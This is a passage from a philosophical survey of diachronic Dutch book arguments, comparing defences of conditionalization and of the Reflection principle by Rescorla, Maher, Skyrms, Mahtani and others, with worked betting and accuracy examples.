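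Some philosophers have used bets like Charlotte's to argue that such mistakes are incoherent. Rescorla, following Sherrilyn Roush, replies that Charlotte is betting on what her credence is, so one can't hold her credence fixed when asking whether she was bound to lose, just as one can't hold fixed how Betty's coin landed. This reply defends Charlotte against the charge of incoherence without redefining any terms.

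Lewis's original bets also depend on people not making mistakes, since Fred profits if he wrongly becomes certain of E and H is true. Rescorla therefore has to show that this weakness can be removed from Lewis's argument but not from van Fraassen's. He distinguishes two kinds of diachronic Dutch book, in both of which the agent and the bookie become certain of the same piece of evidence. The agent is sure to lose money on a *factive* Dutch book if that evidence is true, and on a *non-factive* one whether or not it is true.

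Suppose that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, that each has an initial probability strictly between 0 and 1, and that the agent's credences always obey the probability axioms. She will become certain of one of these propositions, which may be false, and she has a settled rule for responding to each. Two theorems then hold:

- **Non-factive theorem:** if her rule departs from conditionalization for any of the propositions, there is a non-factive Dutch book against her.
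- **Converse:** if she conditionalizes on all of them, there is no non-factive Dutch book against her.

The first theorem, from *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, needs only a small change to Fred's bets. The bookie now offers the late bet whatever Fred has become certain of, but the bet lapses if E is false. If Fred is certain of E, £0.90 is a fair price. If he is certain of not-E, he expects the bet to lapse, so he doesn't mind accepting it. Both tickets stand if E is true and lapse if it is false, so he loses the same £0.04 as before, even if he or the bookie misread the dial.

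The converse follows from a calculation of expected values. The early bets have an expected value of at least zero by the agent's initial credences. Each late bet has an expected value of at least zero by her credences after she becomes certain of E, which are her initial credences given E because she conditionalizes. So if she considers only outcomes in which she becomes certain of the truth, the whole package has an expected value of at least zero by her initial credences. It can't lose in all of those outcomes, but a non-factive Dutch book would have to.

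By this reasoning, an agent who conditionalizes is safe from non-factive Dutch books whether or not she satisfies Reflection. In *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla has since extended both theorems to evidence with an initial probability of 0, such as the exact value of a continuous measurement.

Delia's case shows how someone can conditionalize and still violate Reflection. Suppose that at 10 pm she becomes certain that her credence in H is 0.9, and she conditionalizes on this. Her earlier credence in H on that supposition was 0.7, so her credence is now 0.7 and she is wrong about it. The bookie also wrongly believes it is 0.9 and offers her the £0.90 ticket. She thinks the ticket is worth £0.70 and turns it down. Only the early bets remain, and they would pay her £0.86 if her credence really were 0.9 and H were false.

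Rescorla admits that this is a strange way to acquire a credence. It also seems odd to count an outcome in which the agent's credence is 0.9 when conditionalizing has left it at 0.7. Rescorla counts it because the agent may not know how she will react to evidence, or even what her credence is once she has reacted, so the outcome remains possible from her point of view.

### Whether this answers Mahtani's case

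Rescorla agrees with Mahtani that the Adapted Reflection Principle is no more plausible than the original. He thinks Briggs's test goes wrong because it leaves out worlds where the agent's evidence is false. Rescorla counts every world that the agent can't rule out when she makes the early bets.

He defends this with an example about the planet Venus, which ancient astronomers called Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. Someone with credence 0.2 that Hesperus is Phosphorus accepts a bet that costs her £0.80 if they are the same and pays her £0.20 if they aren't. They are necessarily the same, so she loses in every possible world. But nobody would call her incoherent, because for all she knows, she might win.

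The diner is in a similar position. She will in fact notice whether her credence has fallen to 0.1, but at dinner she can't be sure of that. For all she knows, she will forget the spaghetti and fail to notice the change, and so will the bookie. In that case, her early bets would make her £0.46. So her loss is not guaranteed in Rescorla's sense.

This does answer the case as Mahtani describes it, because SELF-KNOWLEDGE doesn't require the agent to foresee that she will know whether her credence is r. But the case is easily changed so that the diner can rule out, from the start, any failure to notice her own credence. A principle that Rescorla calls Confident Reflection then applies to her. It requires an agent to obey Reflection if her credence will be r exactly when she is certain that it is, and if no other outcome is possible from her point of view. The change removes the outcomes in which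 she would profit, and Rescorla grants that there is a strong case that a bookie can guarantee her a loss.

Rescorla isn't troubled by this, because nobody has such perfect self-knowledge and so the principle does not apply to real people. That is true, but it doesn't explain why self-knowledge should make the difference. The altered diner knows her own credences perfectly, but her memory is still an ordinary human one. Her doubt about it is as sensible as before, and better introspection gives her no reason to abandon it. Rescorla has shown that Mahtani's problem does not arise for people who might misjudge their own credences, but it remains for an agent who cannot misjudge them.

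### Learning one's credences by betting

In the main later reply, *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) question how long a person can remain ignorant of her own credences. They discuss a woman waiting for the result of a fair coin toss. She will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads, but her credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.75, although her present credence is 0.5, so she violates Reflection. If she knew her own credences, she could work out from her uncertainty that the coin had landed tails, but she doesn't notice that she is uncertain.

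A bookie can find out her credence by offering her a bet. Before the toss, he buys ten $1 tickets on heads from her for $5. After the toss, he offers to sell one back for $0.99. If she accepts, the coin has landed heads and she still owes him $9 on the other tickets, so she loses $4.99 overall. If she refuses, the coin has landed tails, and he sells her twenty worthless tickets on heads for $10, which is a fair price given her credence of 0.5. She then loses $5.00 overall.

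She can escape by learning from her own refusal. She knows she would have turned down the $0.99 ticket only if the coin had landed tails, so she should now be certain of tails and decline the other tickets. But then she no longer has the credences that caused the problem. Zollman and Dorst compare her with an "unstable" agent, who always knows her own credences but violates Reflection because she will lose a certainty she has now. They consider three betting arrangements.

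| Arrangement | Unstable agent | Agent who doesn't know her credences |
|---|---|---|
| She posts prices and the bookie responds | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her prices |
| The bookie offers bets and responds to her choices | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her choices |
| The bookie fixes all his offers in advance | Sure loss | No sure loss |

This weakens Rescorla's complaint that van Fraassen's bookie has to know Delia's credence. If 0.7 and 0.9 are the only credences she might have at 10 pm, the bookie can offer her the £0.90 ticket without knowing which she has. She will buy it if her credence is 0.9 and refuse it if her credence is 0.7, which is what he needs. Rescorla's winning outcome remains possible only if Delia can have one credence and bet as if she had another.

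People may well be unable to read their credences off their choices. Zollman and Dorst discuss models from cognitive science in which a credence affects behaviour only through random noise, so that someone with credence 0.4 sometimes takes a bet that suits a credence of 0.5. Such a person's violations of Reflection can last. Zollman and Dorst use the same idea to answer van Fraassen, who argued in 2023 that a person unsure of her credences could end up saying that a claim is 40% likely but that she has no idea how likely she thinks it is. They reply that this sounds absurd only if she knows that her statement accurately expresses her credence. But noise creates a new problem for Dutch book arguments. If people accept bets partly at random, even Alan might refuse one of his whale tickets, so no set of bets guarantees that he loses. Zollman and Dorst suggest judging people by their underlying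 credences and ignoring the noise, but they leave open how much the bookie should then be allowed to learn from people's choices.

None of this helps the diner who is certain to know her own credence. According to Zollman and Dorst, anyone who is certain to know her later credences and violates Reflection faces a sure loss even when the bookie fixes all his offers in advance, which they regard as incoherent. By their standard, the diner's doubt about her memory is also incoherent, a verdict Mahtani rejected in 2012.

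## What a loss across time shows about a rational agent

A sure loss counts against Delia, Fred or the diner only if they would take the bets. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that a sensible person would refuse the bets because she would foresee the loss, a point he credits to a 1987 paper by Isaac Levi.

### Refusing the first bets

At the start of the evening, Delia can work out that taking the side bet and the conditional bet will leave her £0.04 poorer. She knows that if her credence in H rises to 0.9, she will buy the bookie's £0.90 ticket, however foolish that looks to her now. She refuses the early bets because refusing seems to cost her nothing.

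Maher compares the late bet to a tax. Someone with credence 1/2 in rain would normally accept a bet on rain at even odds, but not if she had to pay tax on her winnings and couldn't deduct her losses. Her credence is still 1/2, but the tax makes the bet unfair.

If Delia doesn't know that the bookie will come back at 10 pm, she might take the early bets, and he could then make her lose. But for her this is only a risk. Maher says that his neighbour could shoot him whenever he walks past the house, but that doesn't make it irrational to go for a walk. He also rejects the claim that rational people never expect to make choices they now regard as mistakes, since a rational person might expect somebody to drug her. The claim is also just another way of stating Reflection, so an argument for Reflection can't rely on it.

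Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that Maher has no reason to assume that the bookie leaves if someone refuses his bets. Suppose Fred refuses the early bets and then learns E. The bookie still offers him the £0.90 ticket, and Fred, now excited, buys it. Before the experiment, Fred thinks this ticket will be worth only £0.70 if E is true. He therefore sees a 0.2 chance of overpaying by £0.20, an expected loss of £0.04, the same amount he loses by taking all the bets.

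The bookie can make the sure loss look like the better choice by paying Fred a penny for each bet he accepts. If Fred accepts every bet, he loses £0.01 if E is true and £0.02 if it is false, so his expected loss by his own credences is £0.018. If he refuses the early bets, his expected loss is £0.038, so he accepts them even though he foresees the sure loss. The bookie also means it when he says he will return. If the bookie began with Fred's credences and conditionalizes, he thinks the ticket is worth £0.70 and is happy to sell it for £0.90.

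Briggs finds Skyrms's reply compelling. But it works just as well against Delia, who also thinks the late ticket will be worth only £0.70 and expects to lose £0.04 by refusing the early bets. The reply therefore rescues van Fraassen's argument as well as Lewis's.

The calculation suggests a harmless explanation of Delia's loss. The £0.04 is what she expects to waste if she gets drunk, and she might sensibly leave her wallet with a friend. The same explanation could apply to Fred if he can't help getting excited, but his case is different if he has a choice. Skyrms imagines an agent who chooses a rule for updating and then faces a bookie who shares her initial credences and conditionalizes. She expects to lose money under any rule except conditionalization, for which her expected loss is zero. This is a good reason not to choose Fred's rule, but it doesn't apply to Delia, because she hasn't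 chosen a rule.

Maher also thinks there is nothing wrong with expecting to violate Reflection, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to bring about a change of opinion that violates it. He treats conditionalization as a special case of this requirement.

Skyrms doesn't claim that everyone must have an updating rule, or that rationality requires coherence at any cost. In his example, Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail on. Ulysses could make his later opinion fit conditionalization by becoming certain now that the voyage will be safe if he hears the song. Skyrms and Maher agree that he shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to Simon Huttegger, on which Reflection is a genuine ideal of consistency but falling short of it may be most rational in bad circumstances. On that view, van Fraassen's argument succeeds,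 but Delia still has no reason to change her mind.

### How to value a plan to bet

Lewis's argument also depends on how people value plans. He treated a plan to bet on H if E turns out true as equivalent to a conditional bet on H, which lapses if E is false, and that conditional bet as equivalent to a pair of ordinary bets. He wrote that someone who accepts the plan but rejects the pair has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction".

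McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, argue that these transactions are not always the same. Suppose a gambler has rolled a fair die but hasn't seen the result. She gives credence 1/3 to the sentence "If the die landed on 1, 2 or 3, it landed on 2". Then she learns that the number is even. Since 2 is the only even number among 1, 2 and 3, her credence in the sentence naturally rises to 1. Conditionalization doesn't allow this. Her earlier credence that the number is even and the sentence is true can't have been more than 1/3. Her credence that the number is even was 1/2, so her new credence in the sentence should be at most 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

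A bookie can apparently exploit this. The gambler pays $11 for a ticket worth $25 if the number is even. She also receives $10 in return for agreeing to pay $30 if the number is even and the sentence is true. If she learns that the number is even, she pays $25 for a ticket worth $30 if the sentence is true.

| Result | Ticket on "even" | Ticket she sells | Late ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
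| Even, sentence true | +$14 | −$20 | +$5 | −$1 |
| Even, sentence false | +$14 | +$10 | −$25 | −$1 |
| Odd | −$11 | +$10 | no offer | −$1 |

But the gambler was certain from the start that if the number is even, then if it is low, it is 2. So she thinks she can't lose the late bet if the bookie offers it. She would replace the −$25 in the table with +$5, which makes the total for that row +$29, and she no longer expects a certain loss.

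McNamara and Zhang propose that when an agent learns A, her new credence in B should equal her old conditional credence in "if A, then B", given A. They prove that if she values plans in the same way and is not vulnerable to a synchronic Dutch book, this is the only rule that avoids a diachronic one.

It is hard to see how the gambler would collect $29, because the bookie would have to treat the same sentence as false when settling the ticket she sold and as true for the ticket she bought. In any case, on most theories of conditionals the new rule agrees with ordinary conditionalization about sentences that don't contain "if", such as Fred's E and H. So Fred still loses his £0.04, and the comparison with Delia is unaffected.

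### What the bookie may know

Mahtani limits what the bookie knows, to avoid condemning people like the cricket follower, who changed her mind because she saw storm clouds. Mahtani also limits his strategies, because a bookie who offered Betty a ticket on heads only when the coin had landed tails would always win, but by relying on facts about the coin rather than a fault in Betty. Mahtani suggests that the bookie should see the agent's current credences on a spreadsheet that he can refresh at any time, but not her future ones.

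This is enough for the bookie to beat Delia, but to beat Fred he has to know before the experiment how Fred would react to E. The spreadsheet therefore needs an extra column showing how Fred would respond to each possible piece of evidence. Mahtani thinks that what we let the bookie see reflects our views about what matters to coherence. If so, anyone who adds this column has already assumed that a person's coherence depends partly on how she would respond to evidence.

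Mahtani imagines someone who is eating meatballs and is certain of it. Over the next year, she learns many things that have nothing to do with the meal, and she forgets what she ate. Her credence in meatballs falls from 1 to 0.1, although conditionalization requires it to stay at 1. A bookie who knew that she would forget could sell her a £1 ticket on meatballs for £1 tonight and buy it back for £0.10 next year, leaving her with a loss of £0.90. She doesn't seem incoherent, though, because she has lost evidence, and it is reasonable for her credences to change when that happens.

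Mahtani considers an amended principle that requires a person to adopt her old credence in H given E only if she has learned E and still has all her earlier evidence. The person who forgets the meatballs doesn't violate this principle, but Fred does, because he has forgotten nothing. Which principle a Dutch book supports depends on whether the extra column shows how people respond to new evidence in general or only when they lose no old evidence. Mahtani leaves this open.

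The amendment also strengthens Mahtani's earlier case against Briggs. Briggs could call the diner who forgets her spaghetti incoherent because she fails to conditionalize. Under the amended principle, the diner is no longer at fault, because she has lost her evidence about the meal.

Christopher Hitchcock suggested in 2004 that it matters whether the bookie has to know something the agent doesn't. This might excuse people who forget, since a bookie may have to remember what they have forgotten. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the drug LSQ leaves memories intact, so the bookie needs no extra knowledge to exploit someone who may have taken it. And someone who overlooks a complicated logical truth may be inconsistent even if only a better logician could exploit her.

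### One person at two times

David Christensen's objection is more basic, because he denies that a person's opinions at different times have to fit together. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, discuss his example of a married couple out shopping. Christensen has credence 0.25 in rain and his wife has credence 0.5. Christensen makes a bet with a bookie, winning $1 if it stays dry and losing $3 if it rains. His wife then makes a bet with the same bookie, winning $2 if it rains and losing $2 if it stays dry. Each bet is fair by the credence of the person who takes it, but the couple lose $1 whatever the weather. Nobody would conclude that husbands and wives must agree about the weather, and Christensen sees no more reason why a person must agree with her earlier self.

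Briggs replies that people have to make inferences and plans, which they can't do unless their earlier and later opinions fit together better than two strangers' opinions do. A person should be free to change her mind, but not to adopt a policy for changing it that makes no sense from her current point of view.

Skyrms similarly says that Lewis's argument tests a person's current credences together with her updating rule, rather than her credences on two different days. This makes Fred less like the couple, because if he has a settled rule, he already has both a credence of 0.7 in H given E and a plan to move to 0.9 on learning E. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that this is a kind of inconsistency, but finds it less like believing a contradiction than Alan's mistake about whales is, because Alan has both of his conflicting credences now.

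Planning also gives you a reason to *violate* Reflection. Maher imagines a bookie who lets you bet on either side of a coin toss. You win $1 if you are right and lose $2 if you are wrong, so with credence 1/2 in heads, you would decline. Now suppose that a harmless pill would make you certain of one result, and you don't know which. If you satisfy Reflection, you think that whatever the pill makes you believe will be true, so you should take it and expect to win $1. But the pill would give you no information about the coin, and you would lose $0.50 on average. To plan sensibly, you have to discount the opinion the pill would give you, just as Delia discounts the opinion she might form when drunk.

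Van Fraassen defended Reflection by comparing judgements of probability to promises. In his example, someone undermines her own integrity by saying that she might not marry you even if she promised to. Maher replies that violating Reflection is more like saying that it would be foolish to make the promise.

Easwaran and Stern take a position between Christensen and Briggs. They think that people, or one person at different times, should have coherent credences when they share a goal and can coordinate their actions to achieve it. A couple with a joint bank account may have to agree on the odds they will accept, while a person may have little reason to agree with a future self she can't influence. Fred meets this condition if he can decide in advance how to respond to E, but Delia can't rely on her drunken self to follow instructions. This explains the difference between them better than the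 suppositional test does, but the explanation depends on how much control they have, not on the bets. It also excuses Fred if he can't control his excitement, so Easwaran and Stern accept that conditionalization is not a universal rule of rationality.

### Accuracy without bets

Mahtani's 2012 argument is about bets made at different times, so it doesn't affect the synchronic argument against Alan. It doesn't show that conditionalization is wrong either, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Philosophers have also defended conditionalization by considering how close credences come to the truth.

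The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), added up over all the claims. Easwaran and Stern apply it to a man with credence 0.4 that a Mars rover will launch and 0.6 that it will land, although it can't land without launching. If he swapped the two numbers, his score would be the same if the rover launched and landed, or if it never launched. If it launched but failed to land, his score would be 0.32 instead of 0.72. The swap would therefore make his credences more accurate in one case and no less accurate in the others, and showing this doesn't require a bookie.

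Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument of this general kind for updating in 2006, and Briggs and Richard Pettigrew gave one in 2020 that considers accuracy over time. For example, by Fred's credences before the experiment, if E is true, a credence of 0.9 in H has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, while a credence of 0.7 has an expected score of only 0.21. So by his own standards, he should plan to move to 0.7.

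The figures are the same for Delia, but she already agrees that a credence of 0.9 would be less accurate, which is why she doesn't trust it. The comparison therefore counts against Fred's plan but not against Delia's doubt. Easwaran and Stern point out that Christensen's objection still applies to arguments about accuracy *over time*, since we can replace one person at two times with two people. The objection has less force against Fred's calculation, which uses only the credences he has before the experiment.

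Mahtani's later paper *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* extends her criticism to accuracy arguments and even to the synchronic Dutch book against Alan. She argues that all these arguments depend on the word "guaranteed", which is unclear. A guaranteed loss could be one that occurs in every possible world, in every world where the agent has her actual credences, or under every interpretation of the sentences. Different people count as irrational under each definition. For example, George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on the standard view of names this is true in every possible world where he exists. If a guaranteed loss is a loss in every possible world, anyone who doubts that Orwell was Blair can face one, although they may simply not know that Orwell was a pen name.

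Mahtani considers several ways to deal with this variety:

- **Combine the definitions.** If a person is irrational when *any* definition condemns her, nearly everyone is irrational, because one could define a guaranteed loss as a loss in the actual world. If *every* definition has to condemn her, nobody is.
- **Accept them all.** Each definition then has its own sense of "irrational", and the word no longer means much.
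- **Choose one.** The natural way to choose is to see which definition condemns the people who seem irrational. But then the argument can't persuade anyone who disagrees about who they are.

Mahtani concludes that neither Dutch books nor accuracy arguments can justify any principle of rationality, including the probability axioms. This goes well beyond her 2015 paper, which defended one definition partly because, under that definition, Alan was at fault and Delia was not.

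Mahtani's objection to choosing a definition is probably too strong. One could choose a definition using only undisputed cases, such as Alan and Betty, and then use it to judge Fred. A sceptic could still reject the definition, but the reasoning wouldn't be circular. The objection is more persuasive against the attempts to separate Lewis's argument from van Fraassen's, since Briggs and Mahtani both set out to reject the argument for Reflection. It applies less directly to Fred's accuracy calculation, which compares expected scores and doesn't require either score to be better in every case.
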